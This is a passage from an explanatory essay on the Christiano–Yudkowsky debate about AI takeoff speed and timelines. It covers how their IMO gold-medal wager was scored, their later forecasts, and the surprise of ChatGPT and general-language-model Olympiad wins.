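In 2022 Astral Codex Ten named the debate's winner as "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Metaculus forecasters gave Christiano's version of a slow takeoff a 69 per cent chance, about four points lower than before the debate. Surveyed readers shifted more, with their median answer going from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky). The essay advised readers to move a little towards Yudkowsky if AI met the terms of the Olympiad wager.

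In March 2023, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this kind of technology to become. That counts against his 2021 position, though he has not become a gradualist.

Christiano's timeline had shortened well before the gold medals. In an October 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 40 per cent chance that by 2040 AI could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. He had earlier said that an Olympiad gold might raise his estimate for transformative AI to the same 40 per cent, although a Dyson sphere is a more demanding test.

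After the gold medals in 2025, one commenter on Christiano's post wrote that they had lost track of what the disagreement was about, and recalled that people used to conflate slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. This is a fair criticism of how people scored the wager. Yudkowsky won a bet about when AI would reach a certain level, but many people treated it as a bet about how suddenly AI would get there.

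### What neither man expected

In 2021, short timelines seemed to go with sudden jumps in AI progress, and long timelines with smooth progress. Since then, AI has advanced faster than Christiano expected and more smoothly than Yudkowsky's examples suggested.

They also failed to predict the product that brought most people to AI. They discussed coding tools, translators, self-driving cars, factory robots and romantic chatbots, but not a general assistant that anyone could use by typing a question. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after the first debate, and by October 2025 it had 800 million weekly users. The model behind the first version was only a modest improvement on those OpenAI already sold to programmers, so a small technical step led to a sudden change in use.

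Even when they discussed the Olympiad, they mostly had specialised programs in mind. Christiano and his readers searched past papers for geometry problems and inequalities that such a program could work through mechanically, and he thought people could solve most of the geometry without any AI. This approach fit 2024 reasonably well, when DeepMind used one program for geometry and another for formal proofs. But in 2025 both gold-level models were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English.
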